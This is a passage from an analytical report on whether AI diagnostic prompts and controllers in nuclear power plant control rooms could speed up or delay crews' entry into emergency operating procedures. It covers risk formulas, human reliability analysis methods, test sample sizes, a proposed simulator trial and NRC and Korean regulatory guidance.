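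Crews should treat prompts differently depending on their source. When a fixed-logic monitor finds a reading past its limit, the crew should have to act on the prompt just as it would act on the reading itself. A learned model might instead flag a possible emergency, such as a leak hidden by makeup water, before any reading crosses a limit. Its prompt should name two or three readings and give the crew a short time, perhaps a minute, to check them. If the crew confirms the problem or can't rule it out in that time, it should enter the emergency operating procedures. This limits unnecessary trips without letting a doubtful prompt lead to a long discussion.

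### Crews that wait for the prompt

One-way authority stops the AI from saying "don't enter", but a crew can take its silence to mean the same thing. In a hypothetical case based on the earlier time-margin figures, a crew has 30 minutes and needs 20, including 3 to notice the reading. A new tool cuts those 3 minutes to half a minute in 95 percent of emergencies. In the other 5 percent, the tool gives no alert, and the crew, which has learned to wait for one, takes 15 minutes to notice the reading. It then needs 32 minutes in total, 2 more than it has.

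average time to notice = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 15 ≈ 1.2 minutes

The tool has cut the average time by more than half, but in one emergency out of twenty, the crew now needs 15 + 5 + 12 = 32 minutes and finishes 2 minutes too late. Without the tool, it would have finished in time in every case. Someone evaluating the tool by the average would probably still call it a success.

One way to keep crews watching is to have the ordinary alarm sound first when a reading passes its limit, and to show the AI's prompt only if nobody acknowledges the condition within a minute. This is slower, but the plant's records would show how often the crew noticed the condition before the prompt appeared. If that share fell from year to year, managers would know that operators were starting to rely on the prompt.

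Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators active by giving them good and bad advice in random order. In a working control room, this would conflict with one-way authority, because some of the bad advice would tell the crew not to enter emergency operating procedures. It would suit simulator training, where instructors could mix correct and false prompts and leave some out.

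### Why others would still exclude AI

Opponents of using AI in emergencies can cite the developers' own caveats. Serious accidents are rare, so there is little real data for training. Even the 183 unplanned trips in Korea are a small set for training a neural network, and probably few of them were serious accidents. Developers therefore train models on simulators, which contain only the accidents that engineers have chosen to model. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, react badly to faulty instruments, and perform worse in a real plant than in a simulator. Daeil Lee notes that real signals contain noise that the simulator's signals lack.

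Kang and Lee's partial answer is that if their rules miss something in the first steps, later procedures repeat the safety-critical tasks. But the objection to AI is largely about time, and those repeats come later. Checking a wrong prompt might take two minutes in any accident. That hardly matters when the crew has an hour to spare, but it uses a fifth of a 10-minute margin and all of a 2-minute one.

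It is also unclear whether people could take over if the AI failed. Bye asks whether operators who mostly monitor will keep the skill to intervene, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) warn in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* that computerized procedures that change their own level of automation could significantly affect safety through their effect on operators. An agent that cools the plant for 98 minutes would leave its crew with little recent practice and perhaps a poor grasp of what it had done.

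These objections are strong against letting AI carry out emergency steps, especially when it can reduce safety injection. They also count against relying on an AI diagnosis to choose a recovery procedure. They are much weaker against a prompt from fixed logic, which has no training data and uses the same limits the crew must already follow.

A learned prompt falls between these cases. It could miss the rare accident the crew most needs to hear about, so no one should count on it. But the fastest accidents usually trip the reactor automatically, so a prompt would add little. It would help most with slower problems before a trip, such as a hidden leak or a warming suppression pool, when the crew is more likely to have two minutes to check whether the AI is right.

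## Estimating and testing the risk of delay

An AI prompt is worth having if it prevents more harmful delays than it causes. Counting both kinds of delay in real emergencies would take decades, because emergencies are rare and the tools are new. Engineers can instead split the risk into parts and measure each one.

### Three rates

AI advice causes a harmful delay if the AI misreads an emergency, the crew follows the AI, and the lost time exceeds the crew's time margin. The chance of this in any one emergency is:

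chance of harmful delay = misreading rate × following rate × overrun rate

Invented rates of 1.6 percent, 30 percent and 10 percent give 0.016 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00048, or about one harmful delay in 2,100 emergencies. A plant with one emergency every two years would have such a delay about once in 4,200 years on average, and a fleet of 100 such plants about once in 42 years. A delay counts as harmful here if the crew completes a needed action too late, even if backup equipment still protects the core.

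An AI that stays silent during an emergency has also misread it, and a crew follows the AI by assuming that nothing is wrong. Crews may well respond differently to silence than to wrong advice, so a full estimate would calculate a separate product for each.

The rates are conditional, so the rate at which crews follow the AI covers only cases where it is wrong. That rate can be quite different from how often they accept its advice overall. Stein points out that people check a reliable tool less, so the rate can also change as the tool improves. If developers halved the misreading rate to 0.8 percent and crews came to follow wrong advice twice as often, the risk would still be 0.00048.

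Unusual accidents can raise all three rates at once, because an accident that causes a neural network to err may also confuse the crew. In this invented example, the averages in the last column match the rates above.

| | Familiar emergencies | Unusual emergencies | All emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emergencies | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| AI misreads the event | 0.5% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Crew follows the AI when it is wrong | 25% | 75% | 30% |
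| Delay exceeds the margin | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Harmful delay | 0.006% | 4.74% | 0.48% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.048 percent, as before. The true figure is ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the unusual tenth of emergencies. An analyst who measures each rate on a different set of cases and multiplies the results could underestimate the figure in this way without noticing.

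### A separate path for masking

This formula doesn't work for masking. A controller that holds the pressurizer level up during a leak hasn't misread anything, and the crew has received no advice to follow, so the formula would give a risk of zero. Masking causes a harmful delay when the controller can offset the fault, the crew doesn't notice the offsetting, and the fault stays hidden for longer than the margin.

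Suppose that 5 percent of emergencies begin with a fault the controller can offset, that the crew misses the extra makeup in 20 percent of those, and that 10 percent of the missed cases end in an overrun. The risk of an overrun by this path is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001 per emergency, about twice the risk from wrong advice. For a tool that both advises and controls, the total risk is 0.00148 if no emergency takes both paths. More training data for the diagnosis would reduce only the risk from wrong advice.

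### Why 98.4 percent accuracy does not give the misreading rate

The invented misreading rate of 1.6 percent is 100 percent minus the 98.4 percent accuracy of KAERI's classifier. Bae and colleagues measured that accuracy on nine abnormal states, but the misreading rate is for emergencies.

A network that has learned only abnormal states and cannot output "unknown" would misread every emergency unless another part of the system caught the mistake. On the other hand, some of the errors behind the 98.4 percent figure might be harmless, such as confusing two small faults that lead the crew to the same procedure. The true misreading rate could therefore be far above 1.6 percent, or below it for a different network trained on emergencies.

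Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on one category. If the validation data covered the nine states equally, the network could identify eight of them perfectly and still be wrong 14.4 percent of the time on the ninth. An ordinary accuracy test also ignores timing. It would count a network as correct for naming the right fault ten minutes after the plant met an entry condition, even though that would be too late to help the crew.

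A better test would use simulated emergencies, including types that developers left out of training. In each, testers would record whether the tool prompted operators to enter the right procedure before a set deadline, gave no prompt or supported the wrong procedure. They would report results separately for each type of accident, since the rare types account for most of the risk in the example above.

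### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a tool's true failure rate is p and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n. Passing 300 tests without a failure therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that a tool's failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails. Bye gives a rate of around one in a million for nuclear process control, which would take about 3 million tests without a failure to show.

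Experience at real plants can't supply numbers like these. Kim and Kim counted 183 unplanned reactor trips at Korean plants since 2000. If a tool had handled all of them correctly, we could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below 1.6 percent.

Simulated tests of software are much faster. If each takes a minute of computing, one computer can finish 30,000 in three weeks. But the tests must be independent. Bye notes that machine learning software can, to a certain extent, give the same output whenever it receives the same input, in which case running one simulated leak 30,000 times counts as only one test. Thousands of readings from consecutive seconds of the same leak add little more. And tests on 30,000 leaks of different sizes from one pipe provide little evidence of how the software would handle a broken steam generator tube.

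A retrained network can fail in situations it handled correctly before, so earlier test results no longer establish its failure rate. The developers can rerun the same tests, but they need new cases if they used failures on the old ones to guide the retraining.

Tests with people are far slower. At an hour each, 30,000 crew trials would occupy one simulator for 15 years of ordinary working days. With the three-part formula, engineers don't have to observe a 1-in-10,000 event directly. They could use 3,000 simulations to show that the AI misreads fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000. They could then give 30 crews wrong advice to show that fewer than 1 in 10 both follow it and run out of time. Together, these results would put the risk below 1 in 10,000.

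Each of those limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90 percent. The crews must also face the kinds of mistakes the AI makes in practice. If the 30 trials use obvious errors, the result doesn't apply to convincing ones.

### How human reliability analysis treats time

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a group of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task in given conditions. Risk analysts combine these estimates with equipment failure rates to work out how often an accident might damage the core.

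*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC staff's method, which divides the chance of failure into the chance of running out of time and the chance of making a cognitive error. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) lists five kinds of cognitive error: failing to detect something, understand it, decide correctly, carry out an action, or coordinate with another team.

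The time part compares two quantities, the time available and the time the crew requires. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, use this version:

chance of running out of time = 1 − Φ[ln(time available ÷ time required) ÷ σ]

Here σ describes how widely crews' times spread around the median, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number. Kim and colleagues set σ at 0.3403 using data from HuREX, a database of operators' performance in simulators.

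Applied to the earlier example, in which a crew has 30 minutes and typically needs 20, the formula gives these results.

| Situation | Typical time required | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt saves 2.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 6% |
| No AI | 20 minutes | 12% |
| Wrong advice costs 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 34% |
| Wrong advice costs 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 58% |

Losing 6 minutes would make slower crews run out of time, even though the crew in the earlier arithmetic still had 4 minutes to spare. With the AI, 34 percent of crews would be too late, compared with 12 percent without it. The overrun rate counts only the lateness due to the AI, so in this example it is the difference, 22 percent.

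The estimate depends heavily on σ. Chang reports that times for control room actions vary most when the action takes less than about 20 minutes. In some older experiments, the 95th percentile was up to six times the median. With a spread that wide, the chance of running out of time without AI would be 35 percent instead of 12 percent.

Delayed entry also doesn't fit neatly into either part of the NRC's method. The method defines "time required" as the time a crew takes when it makes no cognitive errors. Chang's example of what this excludes is a crew that starts with the wrong procedure and later returns to the right one, which a misleading AI might cause. Strictly, that case belongs under cognitive error, but a cognitive error estimate is a probability of failure and doesn't measure how many minutes the crew loses before it recovers. The table above departs from the method's definition by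 counting those minutes as time required.

Estimates of the time available are weaker still. Chang finds little information on how much this time varies, partly because operators change it, for example by adjusting the feedwater. Chang suggests that dynamic methods, which simulate the plant and the crew together, may handle this variation better, but that analysts should use fixed values until the NRC has guidance. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives advice on estimating the range of both times. An AI controller also changes the time available whenever it adds makeup water, so an analysis with a fixed 30 minutes would miss masking.

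### What the methods lack for crews with AI

The NRC's database of simulator training, SACADA, includes an example of an unaided crew missing a cue. Fourteen crews went through a scenario in which a cooling water pump tripped. One crew missed the alarm, even though the alarm panel had been dark beforehand and nothing foreseeable made the new alarm hard to see. In their comments, the instructors blamed poor practices and a lack of a questioning attitude.

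One miss in 14 does not give a precise rate, and the true rate could be as high as 30 percent. Chang's more useful observation is that crews in the database missed signals mostly because detection relied on their own awareness. Risk models usually assume that a procedure directs the crew to the cue. They may therefore underestimate how often an unaided crew enters emergency procedures late before a trip, when the crew may have to notice the reading unprompted.

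Existing methods have no ready-made estimates of how likely operators are to follow a wrong AI. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, warn that error data from conventional plants may not apply to highly automated ones. Analysts may need to account for new factors that affect performance and change the values of existing ones.

The NRC's method for analyzing linked failures has a similar gap. It considers how one failed human action affects the next, for instance because the same people perform both or because both use the same procedure. It does not cover how an AI's wrong diagnosis affects the crew, because the diagnosis is not a human action. An analyst might also treat the AI as a colleague who double-checks the operators' work, which would lower the estimated error rate even in cases where the AI caused the error.

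Bye asks whether analysts can assess the people and the AI separately or must treat them as one system, but is fairly optimistic about current methods. Most modern methods start from what the human has to do, and Bye argues that they can still describe the human's role whatever technology the human works with. AI may not introduce new kinds of failure compared with ordinary automation.

Bye is probably right about the categories, because a crew misled by AI still fails to detect, understand or decide. The numbers are harder to estimate, because how often a crew follows the AI depends on the tool and on how long the crew has used it. KAERI has begun to work on the broader problem. Slides by Yochan Kim of KAERI and colleagues list "trust and reliance" among the human performance issues in the APR1400's computer-based control room. Delvecchio and Tesauri describe EMBRACE, a method that uses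 observations in full-scope simulators and covers both errors in following procedures and failures caused by lack of time.

### Delays caused and delays prevented

The harm an AI causes must be weighed against the failures it prevents, and estimates of how often unaided crews fail differ widely. Kim and colleagues applied both K-HRA, the standard Korean method, and the NRC's method to the same 26 operator actions at a French-designed plant in Korea.

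| Action the operators fail to perform | K-HRA | NRC method |
|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | 0.94% | 3.33% |
| Trip the reactor through its switchgear or the power supply to the rods | 0.07% | 3.33% |
| Isolate a faulty steam generator before it overfills | 3.89% | 0.04% |

The methods' estimates for the steam generator differ by a factor of almost 100. Kim and colleagues attribute the NRC method's high estimates for tripping the reactor to the weight it gives to stress and to operators' hesitation to risk an unnecessary, expensive trip. A reassuring message from an AI would make operators hesitate more.

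Suppose an AI prompt would prevent half of the failures to trip the reactor. It would then prevent a failure in 0.47 percent of the emergencies in which operators must trip the reactor themselves if K-HRA is right, or 1.67 percent if the NRC method is. But wrong advice would cause harmful delays in 0.048 percent if the three rates are unrelated, or 0.48 percent if they rise together in unusual accidents.

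If the rates are unrelated, the AI prevents at least ten times as many failures as it causes. If they rise together and K-HRA is right, it causes almost exactly as many as it prevents. The same tool could therefore look excellent or useless depending on the HRA method and on how often the same accident confuses both the AI and the crew. "Half" may also be too high, since the AI would probably also misread some of the emergencies that unaided crews get wrong.

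Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates are too uncertain to settle whether an AI tool delays emergency operating procedures. Comparing similar crews with and without the tool would be more convincing, because errors in the baseline affect both groups.

### A crew trial that measures delay

In such a trial, licensed crews would handle emergencies in a full-scope simulator under four conditions.

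| Condition | What the crew sees | What it measures, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary displays and alarms | The baseline delay |
| Correct AI | An accurate diagnosis or a prompt to enter | Time saved |
| Wrong AI | A confident diagnosis of a milder fault | Time lost to bad advice |
| Silent AI | A display that looks healthy and reports nothing | Time lost waiting for an alert |

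The delay begins when the plant first meets an entry condition, according to the simulator's records. It ends when the supervisor announces entry into the emergency procedure, which a recording can confirm. If the AI also controls equipment, the researchers should take the starting time from a run without it, because the AI's actions could mask the problem and make the delay look shorter.

Most of the scenarios should begin before a trip and develop slowly, as with a small coolant leak or a gradually warming suppression pool. One should include an immediate automatic trip. In that scenario, the AI should have little effect on how quickly operators enter the emergency procedures, so a large effect would suggest a flaw in the trial.

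A crew that has just been misled will check everything afterwards, so each crew can give only one clean result from a session with wrong advice. That session should come after several in which the AI was right, to build the trust that crews would have in a real plant. Researchers should test how crews respond when the AI is silent on a separate group, or on the same crews many months later. They should also rotate the scenarios among the conditions, so that a difficult leak doesn't always occur with the wrong diagnosis.

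Some crews may never enter the procedure. If a run ends after 45 minutes without entry, it should be recorded as a delay of more than 45 minutes, because leaving it out would remove the worst result. Since the exact delay is unknown in such runs, the main results should be the median delay and the share of crews that exceeded the time margin. An average should be secondary, if reported at all.

The number of crews a trial needs depends on how much their times vary. Suppose the typical delay is 8 minutes without AI and 14 minutes when the AI gives wrong advice. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the usual formula for comparing two groups gives about 6 crews per group if times vary as little as in the HuREX figure, and about 60 if they vary as much as in the older experiment with the widest spread. A small pilot could narrow that range before researchers book months of simulator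 time.

Existing training could provide the baseline. SACADA already compares crews' responses with those instructors expect at each point in a scenario, and Chang and Park (2021) discuss using such records to estimate error probabilities. If plants recorded when an entry condition appeared and when the crew entered the procedure, they could learn how late unaided crews are without running extra sessions. They would need to start recording these times before the AI is installed.

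KAERI's developers, Bae and colleagues, intend to analyze task times to determine how much time operators have, then confirm the result by testing the interface. They also want further testing at the site before the system goes into use.

### How this differs from existing tests

The NRC already expects applicants to test control rooms with people. It reviews their human factors work under NUREG-0711, whose twelve elements run from planning to monitoring the finished plant. One part is integrated system validation, in which operators use the complete design in realistic scenarios. According to two NRC psychologists writing for ANS, evaluators check whether workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits.

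A delay trial could use the same simulator and crews as validation, and many of the same scenarios. Validation shows whether a finished design is good enough, so it does not need a run without the AI. A delay trial does, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI made the crew slower. A design might also pass validation because the AI was right in every scenario, so evaluators would have to deliberately include scenarios where the AI is wrong and others where it gives no output.

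Validators pay special attention to "important human actions", which applicants identify from risk analysis and from accident analyses that depend on operator action. These may not include entering an emergency procedure. Kim and colleagues studied 26 actions, and none was entering a procedure, although two were ways of tripping the reactor. Analysts generally model the physical action that a procedure leads to and treat entry as a step toward it.

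When an existing plant changes an action that its safety case relies on, the NRC can use a separate guide, NUREG-1764, to decide how closely to review the change. Park and colleagues report criticism that the guide's methods are too conservative. They add that it makes little use of HRA results and could miss actions that are critical to safety but rank low in the risk calculations.

NRC simulator research can supply some of the missing data. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which participants worked as reactor operators in three-person crews on simulated emergency procedures. The first study compared automation that needed the operator's consent to act with automation that acted unless the operator intervened. The more automatic version led to faster responses in some tasks, but it did not consistently reduce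 workload and sometimes increased the sense of time pressure. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but participants' general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used it.

A delay trial could use the second study's measure of how much participants depended on the automation. But the study's tasks come from emergency procedures that the crew has already entered, so it can't measure a delay in entering them. In earlier experiments in the programme, a formerly licensed operator on the research team also played the senior operator to keep the sessions comparable. In a real crew, the senior operator usually announces entry, so a delay trial would have to give that role to a participant and accept more variation between sessions.

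Research of this kind matters beyond any one tool because, as Watkins and colleagues note, much of the basis for the NRC's human factors guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting.

### What regulators ask for

In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI. As Han and Kim summarize them, developers should establish what the AI is for, which jobs it will do and which will stay with people, what new responsibilities it creates, how people interact with it, and whether they can intervene. Developers should also consider how an AI failure would affect the people working with it. A developer could address delayed entry into emergency operating procedures under several of these headings, but Han and Kim do not mention it in their summary.

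Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule, sets a general standard that "the plant design must reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles" (quoted by ANS) wherever people support safety or emergency functions. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026) explains how staff will plan their reviews. Reviewers concentrate on the parts of a design that matter most to safety and that make human actions difficult, instead of examining every plant to the same depth.

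That approach could favour a delay test, because an AI that influences entry into emergency procedures is new and relevant to safety. The guidance lists several relevant requirements, including those on human actions needed to prevent or limit accidents, the division of work between people and machines, and automatic indication that a safety system has been bypassed. It does not list late entry into emergency procedures. The guidance is mainly for new plants under Part 53, though reviewers may use it for some applications under the older rules. The NRC is still developing Part 57, another rule for very small reactors and other low-consequence designs.

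The NRC's research on autonomy is at an earlier stage. The agency's list of *Research Information Letters* (2026) includes a letter on autonomous operation of advanced reactors, dated May 1. According to ANS, the letter defines "autonomy" and examines how more autonomous plants affect the need for review guidance. Such letters are not regulatory guidance. A companion report, Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, surveys possible future designs and leaves the question of whether existing guidance is adequate to possible later reports.

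South Korea's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, supported two of the studies described here. Kim and colleagues, who include a researcher from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, argue that regulators may lose some independence if they check a power company's risk analysis with the company's own HRA method. The hundredfold disagreement over one action suggests that using a second method could reveal large differences.

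Han and Kim propose additions to NUREG-0711 reviews for plants with AI. Designers would reconsider whether monitoring the AI and stepping in are important human actions. Tests before operation would cover the AI's explanations and changes in its performance. Once the plant was operating, its owner would keep checking that crews could complete important actions within the time limits, since the software and the operators' habits may change. These suggestions come from KAERI researchers and are not binding.

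Of these proposals, that last check comes closest to testing for delayed entry, but Han and Kim do not mention delayed entry by name. The Part 53 provision, the requirements listed in the NRC's guidance and Han and Kim's additions do not explicitly address the specific concern that Bae and colleagues raised in 2023.

Closing the gap might not require a new rule. Under NUREG-0711, the list of important human actions already goes to the people who design displays, write procedures, train crews and validate the control room. If an applicant added "enter the emergency procedure after an entry condition" to that list, with a time limit, each of those groups would have to account for it in their work. The validation team would then need at least one scenario in which the AI is wrong and one in which it gives no output.
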